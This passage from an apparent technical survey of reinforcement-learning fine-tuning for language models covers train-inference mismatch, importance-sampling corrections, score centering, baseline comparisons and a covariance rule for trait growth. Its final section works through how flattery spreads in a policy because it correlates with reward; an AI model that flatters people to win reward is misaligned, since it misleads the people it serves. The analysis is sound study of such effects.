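where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in the weights in the most sensitive direction. Above this limit, each correction overshoots by more than the last. A stronger penalty may therefore require a lower learning rate.

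The moving reference model and a more precise KL estimate together raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. A 3-billion-weight model that answers questions with a search engine improved more, from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA. These tasks had reliable rewards, so the gains don't show whether a moving reference model would be safe with a learned reward model.

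## Training on responses from a slightly different model

The policy gradient averages over responses from the policy being updated. PPO's importance ratio accounts for the mismatch that arises when a program takes several gradient steps on the same batch. Large training systems have two other sources of mismatch. They often train on stale responses, which come from an earlier version of the policy. They also use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical.

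### Stale responses

In synchronous training, generation and training take turns, so each has to wait for the other. This wastes a lot of computing time with reasoning models. Lambert notes that their answers can exceed 100,000 tokens, and that one slow answer can leave most of the processors idle until it finishes. Asynchronous training runs both jobs at the same time on separate machines. The trainer uses whichever responses are ready and periodically sends its new weights to the generating machines.

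The policy lag of a response is the number of updates between the weights that generated it and the weights being trained on it. If version 100 generated a response and the trainer has reached version 108, the lag is 8. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that the lag of a finished response keeps growing until the trainer uses it. The lag of a long response also grows during generation, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes this link between length and lag in a simulated system. Some systems, such as Kimi k1.5 and AReaL, change the generator's weights in the middle of a response, so its beginning and end come from different versions. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) argue in *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories* that importance sampling still applies to these mixed responses.

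Large lags harm training. *GAC* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning tasks with a lag of 16. Synchronous GRPO reached 53.8%. Existing methods for stale data finished 4 to 5 points lower, while the paper's own method, gradient alignment control, reached 53.7%. At a lag of 32, GRPO without such a correction collapsed.

### Same weights, different probabilities

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that training can be off-policy even with no lag. They loaded the same weights into vLLM, a program for generating text quickly, and FSDP, a program for training. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0.

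Most differences are much smaller and come from rounding. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, give an example in the 16-bit format BF16. The next number after 2 in this format is 2.015625, so adding 0.0078125 to 2 lands halfway between them and rounds back to 2. Adding it a second time does the same. But adding the two small numbers together first gives 0.015625, and the total is then 2.015625. A generator works one token at a time while a trainer processes a whole response at once, so they often add the same numbers in a different order.

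In mixture-of-experts models, these errors grow when a tiny difference changes the routing. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap between the two programs' outputs. In an ordinary model, the differences stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but a few were very large. The gap can widen further when developers quantise the generator, storing its numbers in 8 or even 4 bits to make it faster.

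### A bias that accumulates

The proof about baselines relied on the log-probability gradient averaging zero. That holds only when the average uses the same probabilities as the gradient. Write $q_v$ for the generator's probability of token $v$, given the text so far, and $p_v$ for the trainer's. The average is now

$$\bar s=\sum_v q_v\,\nabla_\theta\log p_v$$

which is generally not zero unless $q$ and $p$ are equal.

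Suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B, and both earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. A single logit sets the probabilities. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.5, but a rounding error adds 0.1 to the logit in the generator, so the generator writes A 52.5% of the time. The slope of the trainer's log-probability with respect to the logit is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the average update is 0.525 × 0.5 − 0.475 × 0.5 = 0.025 instead of 0. After each update, the trainer sends its new weights to the generator, which adds the same error again. With a learning rate of 1, about 136 average updates raise the trainer's probability of A from 50% to 90%.

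Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this bias drift. For one token after a given opening, with $s$ as the log-probability gradient of the sampled token, they split the average update in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here $R$ is the reward or advantage of the whole response. The covariance measures which tokens go with high rewards. The drift depends on the rewards only through their average, and its direction is that of supervised fine-tuning on the generator's text. Because the generator is a distorted copy of the trainer and changes whenever the trainer does, the trainer may never match it. Imitating a fixed model would be harmless, because the trainer would eventually match it and stop drifting.

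A baseline now changes the average update as well as its noise. In the example, adding 10 to both rewards would make the drift 11 times as large, while subtracting a baseline of 1 from the original rewards would remove it. This matters in RLHF because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. In a longer response, one baseline per prompt cannot remove all the drift. In the earlier arithmetic example, responses with a slip had an average advantage of −0.25, and those without one had an average of 0.25. The trainer would therefore drift away from the generator's choices after a slip and towards them otherwise, whether or not those choices affected the answer. A value model that predicted the expected reward exactly at every token would cancel the drift on average.

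Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation on a model with 1.7 billion weights that solved Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They slightly altered the generator's weights to create a mismatch. When the generator received the trainer's new weights after each step, rewards of 1 and 0 gave the least stable training and rewards centred on the group mean the most stable, which fits the drift explanation. With a generator that never changed, only rewards of 1 and 0 were stable, which reflects the separate problem of penalising a fixed set of bad examples.

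### Truncated importance sampling

An importance ratio, the trainer's probability of a response divided by the generator's, can correct this bias too. In a series of posts on training collapse, Li and Liu call this whole-response ratio the purest estimator in theory. Like PPO, most systems instead use a ratio for each token, which is less exact but varies less.

Even token ratios can be extreme. Yu and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the squared error of the gradient estimate for a trained mixture-of-experts model. With exact token ratios, the limit was more than 20 times as high as with no correction.

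Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps the ratio at a constant $C$:

$$\tilde k_t=\min\left(\frac{p_{y_t}}{q_{y_t}},\;C\right)$$

The cap is often 2. The table applies it to a policy with three possible next tokens and an unusually large mismatch.

| Token | Generator's probability | Trainer's probability | Exact ratio | Capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
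| C | 0.02 | 0.16 | 8 | 2 |

The generator writes C only 2% of the time, so each C should count eightfold. The cap limits every token's ratio to 2, so C's total weight is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 instead of 0.16. C therefore counts too little in the average update, but the variance of the weights falls from 1.12 to 0.15. Ratios below 1 need no cap because they can only shrink an update.

TIS adds little computation, since the program only has to record the probability of each token when the generator draws it. Lambert lists six open-source frameworks that have adopted it. Yao and colleagues' workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that TIS stabilised training even when the generator was heavily quantised. But *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that such corrections sometimes only postpone a collapse, and it recommends changing the learning rate during training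 instead.

The cap also brings back some drift. If all three tokens earned a reward of 1, the exact ratios would give an average update of zero. With the cap, on average, the logits of A and B would rise by 0.03 and 0.07, and C's would fall by 0.10.

### How this differs from PPO's ratio

PPO's ratio compares a token's probability under two versions of the weights, while the mismatch ratio compares the probabilities that two programs compute with the same weights. Suppose the generator gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer, with the same weights, gives it 0.25. The mismatch ratio is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. If a few gradient steps then raise the trainer's probability to 0.275, PPO's ratio is 0.275/0.25 = 1.1.

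A program that uses both ratios clips the second at PPO's usual limits and multiplies the result by the capped first ratio. This requires the trainer to recompute the probabilities of each response before its first step. If it instead uses the generator's 0.20 as the old probability, PPO's ratio starts at 1.25, above the limit of 1.2. If the advantage is positive, the token then contributes nothing to the gradient, even though the policy has not changed. Unlike PPO's clipping, TIS never sets a token's gradient to zero.

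The distinction is also useful for stale responses. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) warns that standard PPO would hold the policy close to the outdated version that generated the responses. AReaL instead measures the correction from the version that generated the text but clips relative to a more recent one. The documentation for verl describes the same arrangement with three policies: one that generates, one at the centre of the clip range and one in training.

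### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin, who work at Together AI, proposed a different correction in September 2026. It subtracts the drift instead of reweighting the tokens:

$$\tilde s=\nabla_\theta\log p_{y_t}-\bar s$$

The "score" in the name is the log-probability gradient. The corrected gradient averages to zero over the generator's choices, so equal rewards again produce no average update. If the two programs compute the same probabilities, $\bar s$ is zero and the method leaves the gradient unchanged.

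In the three-token example, sampling C with a reward of 1 would normally change the logits of A, B and C by −0.24, −0.60 and 0.84. The drift $\bar s$ is the generator's probabilities minus the trainer's, or 0.24, −0.10 and −0.14. Subtracting the drift from the original changes gives −0.48, −0.50 and 0.98. The correction is the same whichever token the generator samples, so it has no extreme values to cap.

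Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the generator's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. For 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each, storing these would take about 20 terabytes. The method instead stores probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fills in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Run times with this shortcut were within 1% of those of the other methods, and storing even 32 tokens per position gave results similar to the full calculation.

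Score centering still has one error, because it measures the signal under the generator's probabilities. If only C earned a reward, exact importance sampling would raise C's logit by 0.13 on average, while score centering would raise it by only 0.02 because the generator rarely writes C. The two approaches can be combined by capping the ratios and then subtracting the average of the weighted gradients.

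In tests on a model with 0.6 billion weights, TIS trained stably with the smallest artificial change to the generator's weights, but with larger changes it collapsed at about step 180 and step 40. With the largest change, only score centering, alone or in combination, avoided collapse. Score centering also did best with an 8-bit generator. When the generator instead received new weights only every 64 steps, the combination did better than score centering alone. PPO also avoided collapse with these delayed updates but collapsed under quantisation, probably because its clipping suits ratios that come from changes in the policy itself.

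The largest test trained a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems. With the generator in the 8-bit format FP8, uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the generator stored its working memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. Under the most severe quantisation, score centering reached 30%, TIS reached 12% and every other method stayed below 5%.

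These experiments support drift as a cause of collapse, because removing it was enough to stabilise training under severe quantisation. They are weaker evidence of how much score centering helps in ordinary use, where it roughly matched TIS. The team exaggerated the mismatch because milder settings did not separate the best methods in short runs. It expects smaller errors to cause the same collapse over more steps, which would explain why some developers report stable training with 8-bit generators while others see runs diverge at 16 bits. Lambert says that many leading labs have quietly reported using the method, but he gives no results from them.

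### Discarding tokens and matching the programs

Some methods discard tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the programs. IcePop keeps a token only if its ratio lies between 0.5 and 5, so it would keep A and B in the table and drop C. The verl library can also reject whole responses in this way.

A fixed limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. Yu and colleagues express the disagreement as a difference $\varepsilon$ in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and show that

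$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the ratio is 1.58 for a token with a trainer probability $p$ of 0.1, but only 1.006 for one with a probability of 0.99. Calibrated importance sampling therefore uses a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which is tighter for likely tokens. If $\lambda$ is 1, the caps for these two tokens are 1.9 and 1.01. On three mixture-of-experts models, the method had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks among those compared. The cap needs a minimum width, because otherwise it cuts off harmless rounding errors in very likely tokens. Removing the minimum lowered average accuracy from 34.8% to 29.0%.

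Developers can also make the programs agree more closely. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes running both in FP16, which rounds about eight times more finely than BF16. According to Marek and Ryabinin, this greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it.

Matched kernels can eliminate the mismatch between the generator and the trainer. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a processor. Zhang and colleagues at Google fixed the order of every addition and kept running totals in 32 bits. On 64 of the company's TPU chips, the generator and trainer then computed bit-for-bit identical log-probabilities. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, report the same agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with generation speed reduced by 8.7%. Marek and Ryabinin had considered complete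 agreement impractical because it would slow generation too much. The newer figure suggests that the slowdown can be modest, at least for models whose kernels engineers have already adapted.

Matched kernels may make policy lag easier to correct, though they don't remove it. Shen and colleagues describe REINFORCE Zero, which combines matched kernels with uncapped importance ratios. In its developers' own tests, it trained stably for 20,000 updates and still learned at a lag of 64 on tool-use tasks. Its training steps ran 2.4 times as fast as those of synchronous training with matched kernels. The team's explanation is that lag changes the ratios smoothly, whereas mismatched kernels make them fluctuate. If so, the extreme ratios that made a cap necessary came mostly from numerical differences between kernels.

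### What changes with shorter responses

Nearly all of these results come from RLVR. *GAC*, Yu and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues study reasoning or tool use, where responses are often long, and small errors compound with length. Suppose each token's log-ratio has a random error of 0.01. Over 300 tokens, a plausible length for a chat answer, the total error is typically 0.17, which changes the response's probability by a factor of about 1.2. Over 30,000 tokens, the total error is typically 1.7, which changes the probability by a factor of nearly 6. Short responses also finish sooner and at more similar times, so asynchronous training saves less time, which makes it easier to stay with synchronous training.

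Marek and Ryabinin's tests used response lengths closer to those in RLHF, with limits of 512 tokens for the smaller model and 1,024 for the larger. Their stable 800-step run with an uncorrected FP8 generator suggests that a short RLHF run can tolerate ordinary rounding errors. Drift builds up over training steps as well as along the text, so even with short responses, a longer run or one with a heavily quantised generator could still collapse. The KL penalty may slow the drift by pulling the policy back towards the reference model, but none of these experiments tested that with a learned reward.

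Human-feedback training can also use stale responses. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* cites *Asynchronous RLHF*, a study that separated generation from learning and found this more efficient.

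## Whether human-feedback training needs low-variance methods

PPO's value model, the $\lambda$ in its advantage estimates and its clipping all come from research on simulated robots and games. In 2024, when PPO was the standard method for RLHF, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at the AI company Cohere argued in *Back to Basics* that language models need none of them. They also objected that PPO is hard to tune and keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

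They argue that RLHF has less need to reduce variance than reinforcement learning for robots and games. Training in those fields usually starts from random weights, and the early updates are so erratic that researchers accept some bias to steady them. RLHF starts from a pretrained and fine-tuned model, which gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each step, so the gradient should vary only modestly from batch to batch. If so, accepting bias to reduce variance does more harm than good, and plain REINFORCE with an unbiased baseline should be enough.

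The team tested this with Pythia-6.9B on summaries of Reddit posts, and with Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on dialogues from a dataset Anthropic published. The contexts were 512 tokens long.

### Probability on a few tokens

After the first token of a response, the fine-tuned Llama model gave about 60% of its probability to a single token and over 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The policy clearly chooses among few tokens. The team inferred that its gradients therefore vary little, but supported this with training curves rather than measurements of the variance.

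A rough calculation suggests that concentration alone doesn't reduce the noise very much. If a token's logits are free parameters and $s$ is its log-probability gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

For a policy that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, this is almost exactly 1. If the most likely token has an average probability of 60%, it is between 0.40 and 0.64. Concentrating probability on fewer tokens therefore reduces the noise from each token by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. Increasing the batch size by the same factor would have the same effect.

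Pretraining may help more by strengthening the gradient signal. A random policy writes gibberish that nearly always earns the same low reward, so the gradient is close to zero, whereas a fine-tuned policy writes readable answers that vary in quality and therefore in reward.

### Bias, variance and clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether reducing variance is worth the bias by running PPO with $\lambda$ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward was highest at the unbiased setting, $\lambda=1$, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

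The result fits the argument, but it depends on how accurate the value model was. The better-informed value model that Manvi and colleagues tested in RLVR worked best at $\lambda=0$. Poor value predictions may have hurt PPO, and a more accurate value model might have made it worthwhile to accept more bias for less variance.

In Cohere's experiments, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average. When the team removed clipping, and then the importance ratio as well, the reward stayed about the same or rose slightly. But the team took only two gradient steps on each batch, so clipping could affect only the second. MiniMax took 16 steps per batch and found that clipping suppressed useful words. The Cohere result shows that clipping is unnecessary when RLHF training stays close to on-policy, and developers choose whether it does.

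### The win rates

The table shows how often GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred the trained policy's response to the one in the dataset. "Learned baseline" is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and without clipping or ratios.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Dialogue, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 64.1% | 43.7% |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2% | 62.2% | 47.6% |
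| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 55.3% | 37.9% |
| Policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4% | 52.3% | 36.4% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 32.0% | 29.2% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 61.9% | 39.0% |

RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10 points on summaries and by 32 on Llama dialogue. REINFORCE, with one response per prompt and the crudest baseline, also beat PPO on all three tasks. It roughly matched the version that used a learned baseline, so the value model added memory and computation without a visible benefit.

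Reducing variance still helped when it didn't add bias. RLOO, an unbiased method that reduces variance, beat REINFORCE by 6 to 9 points with four responses. Part of that lead probably comes from training on more responses, but a larger sample also helps by reducing noise. The evidence counts only against reducing variance by adding bias.

Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards, with a standard deviation of up to 5. RLOO lost less reward than RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best response in each group. RAFT depends on picking the right response, whereas RLOO uses every response, so errors in the rewards can partly cancel. The test did not include PPO.

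### How good was the PPO run?

On Llama dialogue, the PPO policy wrote an average of 16.5 tokens per response, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. GPT-4 had to choose the more helpful response, and replies of a dozen words are seldom more helpful than longer ones. Such short replies look more like the result of a failed run than a fair sample of what PPO can do. The team tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO.

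With $\lambda=1$, removing clipping and the ratio turns PPO into the policy gradient with a learned baseline. In the paper's ablation, this change barely affected the reward, which makes the 20-point gap between the two methods on Llama dialogue more puzzling. Most of that gap probably comes from a lower $\lambda$ in the PPO run. If so, raising $\lambda$ alone might have closed it.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) got much better results from PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, they found that PPO beat DPO on every dialogue and coding task they tried, with models of up to 34 billion weights. By contrast, DPO beat PPO by 30 points on Llama dialogue in the Cohere experiments. Xu and colleagues' largest PPO model solved 22.4% of a set of competition programming problems, compared with 16.4% for the earlier AlphaCode model with 41 billion weights. They credit normalising the advantages,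 using large batches and moving the reference model gradually. On one coding task, PPO did worse with small batches, which suggests that noise mattered there.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used the same Pythia family and summarisation task as the Cohere team, with four random seeds per model. PPO produced large gains that grew with model size, and their 2.8-billion-weight model beat a 1.3-billion-weight model that OpenAI had released. Their paper lists more than 20 implementation details, which lends some support to the complaint that PPO is hard to get right. Both studies show that PPO can work well in RLHF, but they don't settle whether it beats a well-tuned REINFORCE.

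### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

A team at Google later made a broader comparison. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, completed over 3,500 training runs with seventeen algorithms on Gemma models of 2 billion weights. They gave each algorithm the same computing budget and varied three settings: the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and one setting specific to the algorithm. A Gemma model with 7 billion weights then compared the best policies with the models they had started from. Its verdicts gave these win rates:

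| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with new responses during training | 69% | 69% |
| IPO, a relative of DPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Best-of-N cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several responses. Spangher and colleagues list it among the leading methods, along with IPO, DPO, REINFORCE and GRPO.

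Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points. PPO trailed REINFORCE with a baseline by 10 or 11 points, slightly more than two standard errors of the difference. GRPO's 6-point lead on summaries could be due to chance, as could the baseline's benefit of 5 points on summaries and 2 on dialogue. The judge was only about 70% accurate. Random mistakes would pull every win rate towards 50% and hide real differences, but the judge also belongs to the same family as one of the reward models and may share that model's errors.

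The benchmark doesn't show how a well-tuned PPO would perform either. The team varied PPO's sampling temperature, which controls how evenly the policy spreads its probability when it writes, but not $\lambda$ or the clip range, the two settings in dispute. PPO's best run on summaries with the learned reward used a temperature of 2, the highest value tried, so a higher temperature might have worked better.

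Most of the best runs used a learning rate of 0.0000001, the smallest tested. REINFORCE with a baseline did best at this rate on every task.

### Why noisy updates can still work

Small learning rates help because the benefit of a step shrinks more slowly than the damage from its noise. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $n$ the noise, with an average of zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and $Q$ the downward curvature of the expected reward. A plain gradient step $\eta(g+n)$ changes the expected reward on average by about

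$$\eta\|g\|^2-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(g^{\top}Qg+\mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma)\Big)$$

Suppose $\|g\|^2$ and $g^{\top}Qg$ are both 1 and the noise term $\mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma)$ is 100. A learning rate of 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.4 per step, while a rate of 0.01 raises it by 0.005. If a better baseline cut the variance to a quarter, the largest rate that still raises the expected reward would increase from 0.020 to 0.077. To this approximation, noise mainly increases the number of training steps needed, and a developer who can train for longer at a low learning rate can tolerate a lot of it.

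The noise term also weights the variance in each direction by the curvature, so noise in flat directions adds nothing to it. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) give an example from a different method, evolution strategies, in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. This method adds random noise to all of a model's weights to make altered copies, measures each copy's reward, and moves the original towards the better copies and away from the worse ones. With 30 copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, every copy was worse than the original for much of the training, yet the original kept improving. The team estimates that each update moved the weights about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

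Policy-gradient noise is probably more harmful than random movement of the same size. It consists of log-probability gradients, which point in the directions that change the model's output the most, whereas a random direction of the same length changes it very little. The example shows that a large model can absorb a lot of random movement, but not that it can absorb as much noise from REINFORCE.

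Model size seems to affect how many copies training needs. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 0.5 billion weights got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies, but kept improving with 32 or 64. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did about equally well with 16, 32 or 64. Normalising the rewards also causes some of the apparent intolerance of noise. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), runs with only two random directions collapsed with normalisation and recovered without it. When there are only two rewards, normalisation erases the size of the difference between them, as it does in GRPO.

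Researchers disagree about how well evolution strategies work on large models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports results competitive with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO on mathematics, using 7-billion-parameter models. *Hyper-ES* (2026) calls direct random search "ineffective and unstable" for large models, because random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are nearly always at right angles to the useful ones.

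### Are good weight changes common?

A noisy update would also do less harm if many different weight changes improved the model. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested this by making small random changes to the weights of pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of changes that improved performance on a task rose with model size, and for some tasks most changes helped.

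They turned this into a training method that uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes to the model, keeps the 50 best resulting models and has them vote on each answer. With models of up to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO for the same training computation, but the PPO and GRPO policies gave only one answer per question, without voting. Voting improved those policies too, and a single changed model did much worse than 50 voting together. Some of the improvement was superficial. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights reached 86.7% on school mathematics, and 19 points of its gain came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, while another 12 came from questions it had got wrong.

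Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but disputed the explanation. Instead of changing the weights, they added a fixed random number to each token's logit, with different numbers for each member of the group. After the same selection and voting, an OLMo model with 7 billion weights rose from 63.3% to 81.3% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 74.7% when they changed the weights. Varied answers, selection and voting are therefore enough to produce the gains. Useful weight changes may still be dense, but the success of the voting method is no longer good evidence that they are. Lžičař, in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, adds that useful changes can be dense and still hard to find with a limited number of trials.

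Gan and Isola's direct measurements of single changes remain valid, and they plausibly explain why large models tolerate rough updates. But nearly all the tasks have an answer that a program can check. On the one creative-writing task, voting raised the OLMo model's result by only 0.5 points. None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. Gan and Isola also found that changes that help one task tend to hurt others. RLHF has to improve many qualities at once, so fewer changes may be useful there.

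### Longer responses and larger models

The Cohere team's policies mostly wrote around 50 tokens, while reasoning models can write 100,000. If each irrelevant token adds the same independent noise, a response of 60,000 tokens carries about 32 times as much noise as one of 60, and averaging out the difference would take a batch 1,000 times as large. Pretraining still concentrates the probability on a few tokens at a time when responses are long, but it can't offset an increase that large.

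One part of the argument, that training can work without a value model, has nonetheless carried over. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and MiniMax have used GRPO, GSPO and CISPO, which all replace the value model with a group baseline, on models far larger than Llama-7B and on much longer responses. Value models may still help, though, since the reasoning value model that Shan and colleagues trained had a small advantage over both GRPO and RLOO.

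Later evidence gives less support to the claim that clipping is rarely necessary. Large mixture-of-experts models can collapse in long runs, and GSPO and CISPO change how the ratios are limited but keep a limit. The case for simple methods is strongest in short RLHF runs with one or two steps per batch, which are closest to the conditions that Ahmadian and colleagues tested. Still, reducing variance further without adding bias may improve results slightly, as the shrinkage baseline did in RLHF.

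Teaching materials from 2026 reflect this division. The October tutorial by Zeng and colleagues presents REINFORCE and RLOO as ways to avoid the memory use of a value model, and GRPO as a method that has succeeded in reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes RLHF with PPO and a value model, but also covers GRPO. Published recipes for large reasoning models mostly combine a group baseline with some limit on the ratio, so they are simpler than the PPO of 2022 but restrict updates more than plain REINFORCE does.

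## Which behaviours become more common

A reward is a single number, but a response has many traits, such as accuracy, tone, length and reasoning style. An update that makes a response more probable makes all of its traits more common. A short calculation shows how quickly each trait becomes more or less common and why policies tend to lose variety during training.

### The covariance rule

Take one prompt and an idealised update that multiplies the probability $p(y)$ of every response by the exponential of a small step $\eta$ times its advantage:

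$$p'(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta A(y)}}{Z}$$

The advantage $A(y)$ is the reward minus the expected reward, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For a small step, $e^{\eta A}$ is about $1+\eta A$. The average advantage is zero, so $Z$ is about 1, and each probability changes by about $\eta\,p(y)A(y)$.

Let $z(y)$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's rate $\bar z$ is the average of $z$, and it changes by

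$$\Delta\bar z\approx\eta\sum_y p(y)\,A(y)\,z(y)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,z)$$

The sum equals the covariance because the average advantage is zero. For a trait with rate $q$, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,z)=q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the mean rewards of responses with and without the trait. A trait therefore grows faster if it goes with a larger gap in reward, and also if the policy shows it about half the time. At a rate of 1%, the same gap produces only 4% as much growth as at 50%. A trait that the policy never shows has a covariance of zero and can't grow at all.

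Suppose a policy is equally likely to give each of four responses: one accurate and flattering, one only accurate, one only flattering, and one neither. The reward model gives 2 points for accuracy and 1 for flattery.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Probability after a step of 0.1 | Probability after steps totalling 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and flattering | 3 | 1.5 | 28.9% | 64.4% |
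| Accurate only | 2 | 0.5 | 26.1% | 23.7% |
| Flattering only | 1 | −0.5 | 23.6% | 8.7% |
| Neither | 0 | −1.5 | 21.4% | 3.2% |

The covariance with the advantage is (1.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5 for accuracy and (1.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25 for flattery. A step of 0.1 therefore raises accuracy from 50% to 55% and flattery from 50% to 52.5%. After steps totalling 1, the policy is accurate 88% of the time and flattering 73% of the time. This is also the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=1$. Flattery becomes more common because it correlates with reward, even though the developer never asked for it. The people who compared responses may have slightly preferred it.

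A trait can also become more common when the reward does not depend on it. Suppose accurate responses receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, but the policy flatters more often when its answer is accurate. Initially, 30% of responses are accurate and flattering, 20% are only accurate, 20% are only flattering, and 30% are neither. Flattering responses receive an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4, so flattery has a covariance of 0.05 with reward and becomes more common. Once every response is accurate, flattery levels off at 60%, its initial share among accurate responses.

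Evolutionary biologists use a similar result, the Price equation, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives as

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

Here $w$ is fitness, or the number of offspring, and the second term covers traits that change between parent and offspring. In the idealised update, $e^{\eta A}$ takes the place of fitness, and the second term is zero because a given text always has the same traits. The equation is then exact for steps of any size. The paper describes it as accounting, not an independent law of how a population evolves. The equation gives the change in a trait for known rewards, but forecasting a whole run also requires knowing how the covariance will change as the policy changes.

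### How real updates differ

A plain policy-gradient step gives extra weight to responses that are already probable. If each response has its own logit, the average step changes that logit by $\eta\,p(y)A(y)$, whereas the idealised update changes it by $\eta A(y)$. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.6. With rewards of 1 for the good answers and 0 for the wrong one, both good answers have an advantage of 0.6. The idealised update keeps their odds at 3 to 1 throughout training. A plain step with a learning rate of 1 raises their logits by 0.18 and 0.06, which widens the odds to about 3.4 to 1. The wider gap makes the next step more uneven.

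The research group Geodesic proves that, when two answers are tied for best and training follows the average gradient in very small steps, the odds keep growing in favour of the answer that started out more likely. In its simulations of two answers that start out equally likely, the one the policy happens to sample more at first often comes to dominate if batches are small and steps are large. Larger batches and smaller steps make the runs more alike. The group warns that results from a policy with three possible actions don't prove that language models behave the same way.

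Shared weights cause another departure from the rule, because an update on one response also changes the probability of other responses with similar gradients. This spillover can make a trait more common on prompts where it earns no reward, or less common where it does. The covariance on the training prompts is best read as the direct effect on a trait, without the indirect effect of spillover.

### Why responses become less varied

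The same calculation applies to entropy, $H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Replacing the trait with the log-probability gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\log p\big)$$

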